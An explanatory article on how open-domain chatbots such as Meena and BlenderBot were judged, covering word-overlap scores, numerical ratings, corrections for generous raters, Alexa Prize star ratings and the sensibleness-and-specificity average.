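# Judging open-domain chatbots: sensibleness, specificity and pairwise engagingness

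## Why research chatbots had to be judged by people

An open-domain chatbot is a program meant to converse on any topic, with no task to complete. Between about 2017 and 2022, research groups built many of them. To find out whether a new one was better than the last, they had people chat with it, or read its chats, and say what they thought. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) gives two example replies to "I love tennis." One is "That's nice." The other says that the chatbot loves tennis too and can't get enough of Roger Federer. Both make sense, but most readers will like the second better. The hard part was working out what makes it better and how to measure the difference over thousands of replies.

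Much of the evidence comes from two chatbots from 2020, Google's Meena and Facebook's BlenderBot. Meena was a neural network with 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that learned to converse from 40 billion words of public social-media talk. BlenderBot, which Roller, Dinan and colleagues presented in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), had up to 9.4 billion parameters. It learned first from Reddit threads and then from smaller sets of conversations that displayed personality, knowledge and empathy. Both chatbots are long out of date, but the ways of judging them have lasted better, since developers later used similar judgments to train assistants.

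### No right answer to score against

Researchers can check whether a closed-domain chatbot has done its task, such as booking the right flight. Open-domain conversation offers no such check and, as Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020) observe in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*, has no natural reward. The Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition, used measures such as how long people kept talking, but Roller and Boureau's group object that these reflect how habit-forming a chatbot is more than how good the conversation is. For example, a program that keeps asking users what they meant can prolong a conversation while annoying them.

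The conversations were also less open than the term "open-domain" suggests. In *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, Doğruöz and Skantze (2022) had two annotators sort 50 of Meena's published test conversations into 39 kinds of everyday talk, such as gossip, complaining and making plans. Both annotators put 44 of the 50 under small talk. The program doesn't seem to be the cause, since 49 of 50 conversations between two humans, collected under mostly the same instructions, were also classed as small talk. Strangers tend to do this when told to chat about anything. Judgments of these chatbots are therefore mostly judgments of small talk between strangers, which has no outcome to inspect afterwards.

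Researchers would have much preferred an automatic score, which is cheap and gives the same answer twice. They borrowed several from neighbouring fields. The best known, BLEU, comes from machine translation and measures how many runs of words a program's output shares with a reference text that a human wrote. For runs of up to N words,

BLEU-N = b × exp(Σ βₙ log Pₙ),

where Pₙ is the share of the output's n-word runs that also occur in the reference, the weights βₙ are usually equal, and b is a penalty for output that is too short. METEOR, another score from translation, also gives credit for synonyms and paraphrases. ROUGE, from automatic summarisation, looks for the longest sequence of words that the two texts have in common.

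Scoring by word overlap with a human reference makes sense for translation, because two good translations of a sentence tend to share words, but two good replies to the same message may not. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a speaker who suggests going to see a movie. The human reference reply turns the idea down and asks for something more active. A model's reply accepts and mentions that the film about Turing is out, and it gets a BLEU score of 0 even though it is a perfectly good reply.

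To measure how much this matters across many replies, Liu and colleagues showed 25 volunteers from a computer science department a context and one proposed reply, and asked them to score from 1 to 5 how well the reply suited the context. Each volunteer scored 100 replies from Twitter conversations and 100 from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. Each set of 100 covered 20 contexts with five replies each, of which one was drawn at random from elsewhere, three came from different models and one came from a human. Liu and colleagues dropped two volunteers whose scores agreed too poorly with the rest. They then computed the correlation between each automatic score and the human scores, which is 1 when the two rank the replies identically and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

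On Twitter, BLEU-2 had the highest correlation with human ratings of any automatic score, at 0.36. The correlations for METEOR (0.19) and ROUGE (0.12) were not clearly different from zero. On the Ubuntu forum, no score correlated significantly with the human ratings. When Liu and colleagues split the volunteers at random into two halves, the halves' ratings correlated at about 0.95. People largely agreed on which replies were good, so noise in their ratings doesn't explain the low correlations.

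Researchers most often used BLEU-4, the version of BLEU that counts runs of up to four words, and in this test only four of the replies scored above one in a billion. The other scores were mostly the tiny constant that the formula adds to avoid zeros. BLEU also fell when a reply differed a lot in length from the reference, while the human ratings hardly changed. Liu and colleagues also tried comparing meanings instead of words, using scores that represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with related uses lie close together. These scores did about as badly. One of them gave a high score to a reply that told a sad person how happy the speaker was for them.

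The study is small, with one reference reply per context and raters from a single department. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a larger test might raise the figures for BLEU-3 and BLEU-4, and that BLEU may do better in narrow tasks, where good answers vary less. But the reason for the failure is general, since a question like "What are you doing tonight?" has many good answers with hardly a word in common. Researchers could instead train a model on human ratings to do the scoring. Roller and Boureau's group point out that a program that could score any reply as people do could also pick the best of a thousand candidates, which would make it a good chatbot itself. Building such a scorer may therefore be no easier than building a good chatbot. In 2022, Smith, Hsu and colleagues still held in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* that automatic scores could not replace human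 raters.

### Likely replies and bland ones

Perplexity, another automatic score, measures how badly a language model predicts the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a human actually wrote, rather than comparing finished replies. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and the minimum is 1. Meena's best version reached 10.2.

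Perplexity is attractive because training already lowers it, and Adiwardana and colleagues found that it tracked human judgments closely across different versions of Meena. But it measures only how well a model predicts existing text, not how the program chooses its own replies. With BlenderBot, Roller and colleagues found that changing how replies were chosen, such as by setting a minimum length, could greatly change people's opinions of a model without changing its perplexity. Perplexity is also hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently, and a program that selects its replies from a stored collection, as many did, has no perplexity to report.

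A deeper problem with rewarding likely words is that it can favour stock replies. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a model on film subtitles in the ordinary way, so that it gave high probability to the replies in its data. Its top reply to "How old are you?" was "I don't know", which scored −0.79 on a scale where values nearer zero are more probable. "I'm fine" scored −1.06 and "Twenty-five" scored −1.64. Only 0.45% of the sentences in the training data contained "I don't know", yet four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the model's replies.

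The arithmetic behind this is simple. People who state their age use many different numbers, and each number gets a sliver of the probability. People who dodge the question use the same few words, and those words fit nearly every other question too. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) makes the point in reverse: from "I don't know" it is very hard to guess what the question was. Li and Galley's group built their remedy on that asymmetry. Instead of the reply T that is most probable given the message S, their program looks for the one that maximises

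log p(T|S) − λ log p(T),

where the second term subtracts credit from replies that are probable whatever anyone has said, and λ sets how heavily. The replies to the question about age then became "Twenty-eight" and "Twenty-four", along with an unaccountable "Long".

To see whether people liked the change, they showed judges 1,000 Twitter messages, each with two competing replies. A related version of the method beat the ordinary model by a small but reliable margin. This result should be interpreted with some care, because the judges were told to prefer the more specific reply, and the method is designed to produce specific replies. The group also reported higher BLEU scores, relying on an earlier finding that BLEU tracks human judgment reasonably well. A few months later, a survey by Liu and colleagues gave much less reason to rely on BLEU.

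Human judges can also favour bland replies if they are asked only whether a reply makes sense. Adiwardana and colleagues made a simple program, GenericBot, that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers, people paid online for small tasks, labelled 70% of its replies as making sense, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot from Microsoft. The value of a human evaluation therefore depends on the question asked, which is one of several things the researcher has to settle.

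### The choices behind every human evaluation

Smith and colleagues sort the existing methods by a few basic choices, such as whether the judge sees one system at a time or two. To score a single system, the judge has to place it on a mental scale, which people do unreliably. They are better at saying which of two things has more of some quality. But the number of possible pairs grows quickly as systems are added, and eight chatbots make 28 pairs.

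The judge can assess each turn (one message by one speaker) or the whole dialogue. Judging by turns shows where a conversation went wrong and yields more data from each chat. Judging the whole dialogue can reveal faults that don't show in any single message, such as telling the same story three times.

A chat can be judged by someone who took part in it or by someone who only reads it. Participants know whether the replies answered what they meant. Readers may find the chat harder to judge, but researchers can show old conversations to new readers, and so compare a new chatbot with last year's without collecting last year's chats again. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) compares several methods using only readers, which shows that even a rating scale does not require the judge to have taken part in the chat.

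Finally, evaluations differ in how they obtain the replies to be judged. In static evaluation, every system replies to the same fixed set of contexts, a context being the turns that precede the reply. In interactive evaluation, a person holds a live conversation with the program. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) notes that static evaluation takes less time and labour but is probably less reliable, since a single reply to a context that someone else prepared leaves out most of what happens in a conversation. Self-chat also takes less human effort than live chat, because one model plays both speakers and people only judge the result. Smith and colleagues advise some scepticism about self-chat because no human steers the conversation, though they grant that it has proved useful in practice.

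The three main procedures combine these choices as follows.

| Procedure | Systems at a time | What the judge assesses | Who judges | Where the replies come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likert rating: a score on a short scale, such as 1 to 5 | One | The whole dialogue | Usually the person who chatted, sometimes a reader | Usually live chat |
| Sensible and specific labels, averaged into a score called SSA | One | Each reply | The person who chatted, or readers | Fixed contexts or live chat |
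| ACUTE-Eval: a choice between two speakers | Two | Two whole dialogues, side by side | A reader | Recorded live chats or self-chat |

Smith and colleagues also tested pairwise per-turn comparison. At every turn, the person chatting sees a candidate reply from each of two systems and picks the one the conversation will continue from.

### Reading the numbers

Researchers need to know whether the judges agree with one another, whatever the procedure. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which judges give the same answer. Five crowdworkers labelled each of Meena's replies, and Adiwardana and colleagues report 76% agreement on whether a reply made sense and 66% on whether it was specific to its context. These figures make the agreement look stronger than it was, because with only two possible labels, judges who guessed would agree at least half the time, and more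 often if one label were much more common than the other.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. For yes-or-no labels it amounts to

alpha = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than luck would give. The 76% corresponds to an alpha of 0.42 and the 66% to 0.30. Working backwards from the first pair of figures, chance alone would have produced agreement of roughly 59%. Adiwardana and colleagues call the agreement reasonable, given that the questions are subjective and that the final score averages over all of a chatbot's replies. That is fair as far as it goes. Averaging evens out the judges' random slips, but it leaves in place any bias that most of them share.

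Pairwise comparisons are usually reported as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer a given system. Two equally good systems should each score about 50%. Li, Weston and Roller (2019) checked this in *ACUTE-EVAL* by comparing a model with itself, and the results were close to 50-50.

A win rate means little without the number of judgments behind it. A test of statistical significance estimates how often luck alone would produce a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. If a chatbot wins 60% of ten comparisons, tossing a coin would give a split at least that uneven about three times in four. With a hundred comparisons it would do so about 6% of the time, which just misses the customary threshold of 5%, and with a thousand practically never. When judges compared BlenderBot's conversations with Meena's, they preferred BlenderBot as the partner for a long conversation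 by 75% to 25%, and chose it as the more human-sounding speaker by 65% to 35%. By this test, luck would produce either result less than one time in a hundred.

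## Rating a whole conversation on a numerical scale

In the most familiar kind of human evaluation, a person chats with a chatbot for a set number of turns and then gives it a numerical score. Researchers collect about a hundred of these conversations for each system and compare the average scores.

In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) set up a version that later groups copied. They had crowdworkers write 1,155 personas, each a character sketch of about five sentences such as "I like to ski." They then paired workers, gave each one a persona, and had them chat to get to know each other. These conversations became a training set called PersonaChat. When the group tested a chatbot, it took the place of one worker, and the other wasn't told. Afterwards the human scored the partner's fluency, engagingness and consistency, and guessed which of two personas the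 partner had been playing.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, two humans talking to each other scored 4.25 out of 5 for engagingness, while the best chatbot scored 3.88 and one trained on Twitter scored 1.75. Gaps that wide are hard to attribute to chance, but the smaller differences are less certain. The researchers conclude that giving a model a persona made it more consistent, by 0.16 points for one kind of model and 0.08 for another, but not more engaging. Individual scores varied so much that, with a hundred conversations per model, the difference between two averages would typically change by about 0.19 from one batch of raters to the next. The researchers say that the spread of the ratings obscures the subtler differences.

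The organisers of ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot contest, reused the PersonaChat task but asked workers only to rate how much they had enjoyed the chat and to guess the chatbot's persona. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019) report in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* that six teams reached the final round and that each system had 100 conversations with crowdworkers. The winner, Lost in Conversation, scored 3.11 out of 4. Hugging Face came second with 2.68, the last team scored 1.60, and humans scored 3.48. The persona guess measured something other than enjoyment. Raters identified the last-placed chatbot's persona 93% of the time, and the organisers often saw chatbots recite their persona sentences almost word for word.

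In the Alexa Prize, the raters were ordinary owners of Amazon's voice devices. Someone who asked to chat was connected at random to one of the competing chatbots, without learning which, and could stop at any time. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) describes hundreds of thousands of ratings from the competition.

| | PersonaChat study | ConvAI2 | Alexa Prize |
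|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | Paid crowdworker | Paid crowdworker | Alexa user |
| Length | 6 to 8 turns each | 4 to 6 turns | As long as the user likes, 12 turns on average |
| Question | How fluent, how engaging and how consistent was the other speaker? (three scores) | "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" | "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" |
| Scale | 1 to 5, with 3 meaning "OK" | 1 to 4 | 1 to 5 stars |

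These questions differ more than they appear to, since someone can enjoy a chat without wanting another. Workers in the PersonaChat study also had to disregard fluency when they scored engagingness, whereas ConvAI2 raters could mark a chatbot down for clumsy English.

Whether raters are paid matters too. The ConvAI2 organisers also invited unpaid volunteers to chat with the systems on Facebook Messenger and Telegram. One volunteer typed little except "Bye" and then gave the chatbot 5 out of 5. So many of these conversations were senseless, offensive or off-task that the organisers threw out the whole round.

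### Less repetition, more questions

Average ratings rank chatbots but don't explain why people prefer one to another. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) looked for reasons by varying one behavior at a time in a single model trained on Twitter messages and PersonaChat: how much it repeated itself, how specific its words were, how closely its replies related to the partner's last message, and how often it asked questions. More than 100 crowdworkers rated each of the 28 resulting versions after a six-turn chat.

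The group used two methods of control. In conditional training, they labelled every reply in the training data with the attribute they wanted to control and gave the model the label as extra input. They could then choose the label when the model chatted. This worked well for questions, because a program can spot a question mark, and the group could ask for questions in, for example, 70% of replies. The other method, weighted decoding, leaves the model alone and changes how it picks words. Each candidate word w gets the score

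log p(w | conversation so far) + Σ aᵢ fᵢ(w),

where each fᵢ measures some feature of the word and the weight aᵢ sets how strongly to encourage or discourage it. To reduce repetition, the group penalised words that would complete a two-word sequence from one of the chatbot's earlier replies. For specificity, they rewarded rare words. Their measure of rarity was log(R/c), rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where R is the number of replies in the data and c is the number that contain the word. For relatedness, they rewarded words close in meaning to the partner's last message.

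Weighted decoding can produce nonsense if the weights are too large. When its partner said they were studying law, a version of the chatbot with a large weight on rare words answered, "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test."

After each chat, workers answered eight questions, most of which had four possible answers, scored 1 to 4. The table gives average scores for the ordinary model, for the model with less repetition, for the most engaging version (which also asked more questions), and for humans. See and colleagues adjusted all the scores to correct for generous and harsh raters, using a method described below.

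| Quality and question | Ordinary model | Less repetition | Less repetition, more questions | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagingness: "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" | 2.29 | 2.82 | 2.99 | 3.04 |
| Interestingness: "How interesting or boring did you find this conversation?" | 2.29 | 2.84 | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| Inquisitiveness: "How much did the user try to get to know you?" (3 is best, 4 is too much) | 2.42 | 2.62 | 2.66 | 2.44 |
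| Listening: "How much did the user seem to pay attention to what you said?" | 2.47 | 3.10 | 3.11 | 3.32 |
| Avoiding repetition: "How repetitive was this user?" (1 to 3) | 2.08 | 2.86 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Fluency: "How naturally did this user speak English?" | 3.09 | 3.53 | 3.54 | 3.36 |
| Making sense: "How often did this user say something which did NOT make sense?" | 3.35 | 3.58 | 3.47 | 3.68 |
| Humanness: "Do you think this user is a bot or a human?" | 1.71 | 2.40 | 2.35 | 3.35 |

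Reducing repetition helped most. About 47% of the ordinary model's two-word sequences had already appeared in its earlier replies, compared with 5% for humans. Judges who saw one reply at a time would have missed this repetition. Reducing that share to below 1% improved every score in the table and closed about 70% of the engagingness gap between the ordinary model and humans.

Engagingness was highest when about 66% of the chatbot's replies contained a question, more than twice the human rate of 29%. Workers thought the chatbot listened best at a lower rate, about 49%. When nearly every reply contained a question, engagingness fell, but only 12% of workers complained of too many questions. The ConvAI2 organisers suspected that Hugging Face lost the contest because its chatbot asked too many questions. It opened a reply with a question word 107 times in 100 conversations, while humans did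 so 12 times. The two findings are compatible if people like questions up to a point but rarely identify them as the problem when there are too many. See and colleagues add that workers may put up with more questions than they would from a real acquaintance, because the PersonaChat task is to get to know each other.

Using rarer words also helped, up to roughly the rarity of human speech. That version scored 2.96 for engagingness, though it was slightly less fluent and made slightly less sense. See and colleagues were surprised that its interestingness score rose only from 2.84 to 2.94. They then showed other workers pairs of finished conversations and asked which speaker was more interesting. About 76% chose the more specific version over the one that only had less repetition. The researchers suspect that workers giving a score had been rating how interesting the task was instead of how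 interesting the chatbot was. They also think people mean such different things by "interesting" that scores for it are hard to compare.

Making replies more related to the partner's last message didn't help. See and colleagues had read 100 examples and picked a setting that ignored the partner less often, but crowdworkers rated that version a slightly worse listener than the version without the control. It used rarer words and made less sense. See and colleagues think the crowdworkers minded slight nonsense more than the researchers did, and minded bland, unrelated replies less.

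The differences among the better versions are small. Asking more questions added 0.17 to engagingness and using rarer words added 0.14, but each score was uncertain by about 0.1. A version that further limited repetition, without controlling questions or word rarity, scored 2.97. The group discovered this only after building the other versions. The evidence that repetition spoils a chat is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate of questions.

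The most engaging version nearly matched humans on engagingness, at 2.99 against 3.04, but scored a full point below them on humanness. On the humanness scale, 2 means "probably a bot" and 3 means "probably a human", and no version scored above 2.62. See and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can be enjoyable without seeming human. The gap in humanness is too wide to doubt, but I would be more careful about the near-tie in engagingness. Some of it may come from the imprecise question, because workers who were rating the task would give a good chatbot and a human similar scores.

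### Generous raters and harsh ones

Some people give high marks and others give low ones, which can put the wrong chatbot on top. Suppose a generous rater gives chatbot A a 4 and chatbot B a 3, while a harsh rater gives A a 2 and B a 1. Both prefer A by one point. Now suppose that each chatbot has ten conversations, but A happens to draw the harsh rater eight times and the generous one twice, while B draws them the other way round. The averages are

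A: (2 × 4 + 8 × 2) / 10 = 2.4

B: (8 × 3 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 2.6

B wins, although neither rater prefers it. More conversations won't help if the mix of raters stays the same.

Real raters differ in this way. After ConvAI2, two annotators reread a sample of conversations from the top two systems without knowing which was which. The original crowdworkers had given these conversations averages of 3.29 for Lost in Conversation and 2.80 for Hugging Face. One annotator gave 2.78 and 2.47, and the other gave 2.71 and 2.00. The crowdworkers and both annotators ranked Lost in Conversation first, but the crowdworkers' average for Hugging Face was higher than either annotator's average for Lost in Conversation.

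Kulikov, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, proposed a statistical repair. They treat the score that rater j gives to system i as

Sᵢⱼ = Mᵢ + Bⱼ + noise,

where Mᵢ is the system's underlying quality and Bⱼ is the rater's generosity, positive for lenient raters and negative for harsh ones. Nobody observes either quantity directly. The method starts from the assumptions that a system could be anywhere on the scale and that a rater's generosity is probably near zero, and then works out which values best account for all the scores together. In the example above, the two raters differ by two points on each chatbot, so the natural estimates of their generosity are +1 and −1. Subtracting these from their scores gives A a 3 and B a 2, the order both raters wanted.

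Kulikov and colleagues had 41 raters score about 200 whole conversations on a numerical scale. They used a single trained model with three ways of searching for a reply. Greedy search takes the most likely word at each step, beam search tracks several partial replies at once, and iterative beam search repeats beam search to find more varied candidates.

| | Raw average | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
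| Greedy search | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Beam search | 2.67 | 2.70 |
| Iterative beam search | 2.80 | 2.67 |
| Human | 3.62 | 3.37 |

The correction widened the gap between greedy search and the other two methods, and swapped the order of those two. Each corrected score has an uncertainty of about 0.25, so the difference between those two is too small to rank them. In ConvAI2, the same correction left the order of the systems unchanged. *Multi-Turn Beam Search for Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2019) applies the correction to 1,516 conversations with 332 raters, on the grounds that raw scores are unfit for comparing systems.

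The correction needs raters who have scored more than one system, since otherwise a low score could equally come from a harsh rater or a bad chatbot. It also treats each rater's harshness as constant, so it can't adjust for someone who is harsh only on chatbots that ask questions, or whose standards change from day to day.

Numerical ratings are also subject to anchoring, the tendency to judge later things by the first one seen. A rater whose first chatbot was dreadful may judge a mediocre one by that standard. There is little evidence on how much this affects chatbot ratings. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) describes no earlier research on the question, even though human ratings were routine by then. Varying the order in which raters meet the systems spreads the effect across the systems but doesn't remove it from any one person's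 scores.

Comparing scores from different papers is riskier still. In the first ConvAI contest, in 2017, people discussed a paragraph from an article and then gave scores from 1 to 5 for quality, breadth and engagement, according to *The RLLChatbot* (2018). The best chatbot scored about 2.7, which can't be compared with the next year's winning score of 3.11 because that contest used a different task and a four-point scale. Even when the task and question stay the same, the raters change. Humans scored about 3.5 for engagingness in ConvAI2 but 3.3 before correction in See and colleagues' study, a difference as large as the gain from asking more questions.

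Correcting for raters' generosity doesn't make scores from different studies comparable. If every rater in a study is equally generous, the scores look the same as they would if every chatbot were better. See and colleagues therefore used raw scores to compare their best version with the ConvAI2 winner, and both had about 3.1. They warned that corrected scores from the two studies were not comparable. To compare a new chatbot fairly with an old one, researchers have to have new raters judge both.

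### Five stars from real users

Alexa users chose to have their conversations, which makes their opinions attractive as evidence. But they were untrained and unpaid, and only about 20% left a rating, according to *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE* (2021). Users who rate a chat may differ from those who don't.

Users' ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.5 on a five-point scale. Venkatesh and colleagues found low agreement between users and suggested that one person may give five stars to a funny chatbot that another finds ignorant. The average rating was 3.0 stars among all users, 2.8 among people who had talked to the same chatbot at least twice, and 2.4 among a group recruited to judge engagement. Yet the chatbots' averages from these groups correlated at about 0.9, so the groups largely agreed on which chatbots were better.

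The star ratings were also coarse. In five smaller studies, Amazon's researchers had each person rate three chatbots, and people often gave several of them the same score despite having a clear order of preference.

Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, examined how far a single rating can be trusted. They took 3,608 ten-turn conversations about films between Alexa users and Gunrock, the chatbot that won the 2018 competition. Because the topic, length and chatbot were the same throughout, they could not explain differences in the ratings. Users gave five stars to 44% of the conversations and one star to 11%. Online product reviews are also concentrated at the top of the scale. An expert who read 50 of the five-star conversations gave 27 of them four stars or fewer.

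The group then had two researchers with experience of chatbots compare about 400 pairs of conversations. For each pair, they said which conversation would be more likely to bring a user back, or that they couldn't tell. The two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.83 (on the same scale as alpha). After Liang and colleagues dropped the undecided pairs, the experts' choices disagreed with the users' star ratings on about a third of the rest.

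| Gap between the two users' ratings | Share of pairs where experts preferred the lower-rated conversation |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 45% |
| 2 stars | 38% |
| 3 stars | 22% |
| 4 stars | 16% |

A one-star gap thus predicted the experts' judgments little better than chance. The users weren't necessarily wrong, since the experts only read the conversations, and a user who laughed at a clumsy joke may have sincerely given five stars. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* reports a similar mismatch in 100 Alexa Prize conversations that one of its authors rated again, but draws no firm conclusion from it.

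The noise matters less when researchers compare whole systems. Liang and colleagues accept that a large number of ratings can show which of two chatbots is better. Ratings are much less useful for finding which conversations went badly, or where. For that reason, annotators labelled the individual turns of some 15,000 Alexa Prize conversations, as described in *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018).

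Noisy ratings are also hard to predict. In the PARADISE study of a later Alexa Prize chatbot, the best model of users' ratings explained only 13.5% of their variation, while another model explained 86% of the variation in conversation length. The study suggests that length could therefore be the more reliable sign of quality, although being easy to predict doesn't make it a good measure.

Liang and colleagues tried instead to clean the ratings. Their program first learns to tell real conversations from copies with one message replaced by a random one. It then replaces each user's rating with the average rating of the most similar conversations. Finally, it estimates how much each rated conversation helps or harms its training and discards the harmful ones. The program picked the same conversation as the experts in 89% of new pairs, excluding those on which the experts couldn't decide.

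## Labelling each reply as sensible and specific

Adiwardana and colleagues evaluated Meena by having judges label each reply separately instead of scoring the whole conversation. They also replaced the numerical scale with two yes-or-no questions, so judges don't have to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. A lenient judge can still say yes too often.

### Two questions in order

The judge first decides whether the reply makes sense in its context. Under the instructions, the judge uses common sense and answers no if anything seems off, for instance if the reply is confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. The judge also answers no if the speaker contradicts an earlier statement, such as by claiming not to like movies just after claiming to like science-fiction films.

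If the reply makes sense, the judge then decides whether it is specific to the context. In response to "I love tennis", a reply about Roger Federer is specific, but "That's nice" isn't, because it would fit dozens of other messages. A reply that doesn't make sense automatically counts as not specific, however detailed it is.

The specificity question is needed because programs like GenericBot can score well on sensibleness with stock answers. 70% of GenericBot's replies were sensible, compared with 62% of DialoGPT's, but none were specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. Averaging the two percentages gives GenericBot 35% and DialoGPT 51%, which ranks them in the order most people would expect.

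Adiwardana and colleagues chose these questions after several rounds of pilot studies, before they tested any chatbot. They found that further questions added no information and that more subjective ones made judges agree less. Specificity is the more subjective of the two, and judges agreed less about whether Meena's replies were specific than about whether they made sense.

### Fixed contexts and live chats

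For static evaluation, the group compiled 1,477 contexts, called the Mini-Turing Benchmark. They started with 315 single messages such as "How are you?", some of them from transcripts of the Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that try to pass as human. They extended these into 500 contexts of two turns and 662 of three. Each chatbot replies to every context, and five crowdworkers label each reply, so evaluating a chatbot once takes 7,385 answers to the first question alone.

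For interactive evaluation, a crowdworker chats with the program about anything and labels each of its replies. The chatbot opens with "Hi!" and the conversation lasts between 14 and 28 turns, about half of them the chatbot's. The group collected 100 conversations, and so at least 700 labelled replies, for each model. Unlike the judge in a Turing test, who has to work out whether the other speaker is a machine, the crowdworkers knew from the start that they were talking to an experimental chatbot, so deceiving them gave a program no advantage.

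The scores were fairly repeatable. Adiwardana and colleagues ran the static and live chat evaluations seven times each on the same version of Meena, with new replies each time. Scores typically varied by about two points in static evaluation and one point in live chat.

The fixed contexts are mostly small talk and questions about likes and dislikes, with no arithmetic or factual questions such as how fast a cheetah runs. They are also too short to show whether a chatbot starts repeating itself ten turns into a conversation. Live chats can show this, but they give a lot of weight to greetings and farewells. In the shortest conversation allowed, one hello and one goodbye make up two of the chatbot's seven replies.

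Cleverbot, a chatbot on the web, scored 44% with fixed contexts and 56% in live chat. Adiwardana and colleagues suspect that it did better in live chat because it handled greetings and goodbyes well and could steer people towards topics it knew. Meena and DialoGPT each scored about the same in both settings.

### What the average rewards

The Sensibleness and Specificity Average, or SSA, is

SSA = (percentage of replies labelled sensible + percentage labelled specific) / 2.

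The table gives the results from live chat. Mitsuku is a chatbot that has won the Loebner Prize five times, and XiaoIce is a Chinese chatbot that Microsoft developed. The last column is the percentage of replies labelled specific divided by the percentage labelled sensible.

| | Sensible | Specific | SSA | Share of sensible replies that were also specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 75% | 86% | 77% |
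| Mitsuku | 72% | 40% | 56% | 56% |
| Cleverbot | 68% | 45% | 56% | 66% |
| DialoGPT | 57% | 39% | 48% | 68% |
| XiaoIce | 45% | 17% | 31% | 38% |

The basic version of Meena scored 72% and an improved version scored 79%.

Because only a sensible reply can be specific, the same score can be written as

SSA = S × (1 + r) / 2,

where S is the percentage of sensible replies and r is the share of those that are also specific. The percentage of specific replies on its own can mislead, because a chatbot can lose specificity just by talking nonsense. Adiwardana and colleagues note that DialoGPT scores poorly on specificity, and their impression from its transcripts is that it prefers brief, generic replies. Yet when DialoGPT made sense, it was specific about as often as Cleverbot and more often than Mitsuku. Much of its low score comes from replies that failed the first question.

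The formula also implies something about what kind of chatbot will score well. This is a deduction from the definition and not a finding of Adiwardana and colleagues. A reply that doesn't make sense earns 0, a sensible but vague one earns ½, and a sensible and specific one earns 1. SSA is the average of these marks. Suppose a chatbot can give either a vague reply, which has a chance v of making sense, or a detailed one, which has a chance q of making sense and is sure to be specific if it does. On average the vague reply earns v/2 and the detailed one earns q. The detailed reply is therefore the better bet whenever

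q > v/2.

Suppose someone asks what is nice about Fiji. The reply "Lots of things" might make sense 95% of the time and so score 0.475 on average, while a remark about the diving that makes sense only 60% of the time would score 0.6. A chatbot that always gave the second kind of reply would have a higher SSA, but 40% of its replies would be nonsense, compared with 5% for the first kind.

Judges sometimes fail to recognise a detailed reply as specific, which makes risking one slightly less attractive. If they label a share s of the sensible detailed replies as specific, the threshold rises to v/(1 + s). If s is 77%, the figure for humans in the table, a detailed reply still needs to make sense only about 56% as often as a vague one.

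The threshold depends on giving the two percentages equal weight, which Adiwardana and colleagues do without arguing for it. If sensibleness counted for 80% of the score, the detailed reply would have to make sense at least 80% as often as the vague one. Equal weighting also leaves Mitsuku and Cleverbot tied under SSA. Mitsuku would rank higher if sensibleness counted for more than half the score, and Cleverbot would if it counted for less.

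Meena learned to predict the next token, not to maximise SSA, so the incentive didn't affect its training directly. But the researchers used SSA to compare ways of choosing its replies, and anyone who picks settings this way will tend to get a chatbot whose replies include detail even when it's risky.

### Jokes, farewells and invented holidays

Jokes can be hard to label under these rules. In one conversation that Adiwardana and colleagues selected as an example, Meena said that cows go to college, then claimed that one had studied "bovine sciences" at Harvard and that horses go to "Hayvard". The first remark is literally false, and judges are instructed to reject false statements, but a judge who sees the joke will probably accept it. The same reply can therefore get 0 or 1. Being funny adds nothing to the score, since an ordinary question about someone's weekend can also get 1. Adiwardana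 and colleagues give missed attempts at humour as one reason that humans score below 100%.

Short acknowledgements can be appropriate and still lose half a mark for not being specific. When someone named Fiji as a favourite island, the judges labelled GenericBot's "ok" sensible but not specific. In *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models*, Bae, Kwak and colleagues (2022) used the same labels for a Korean chatbot that phones older people who live alone. At the end of one call, the chatbot promised to ring again later. All five judges found this reply sensible, but only two found it specific, so it scored ½ by majority vote.

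People often give generic replies such as "sounds good", and a quarter of the human replies in Google's live chats weren't specific. A chatbot that never gave such replies could score higher than the humans' 86% while sounding less like a person. The human score is therefore a useful reference point but not an upper limit, and a chatbot that exceeded it would not necessarily be better at conversation.

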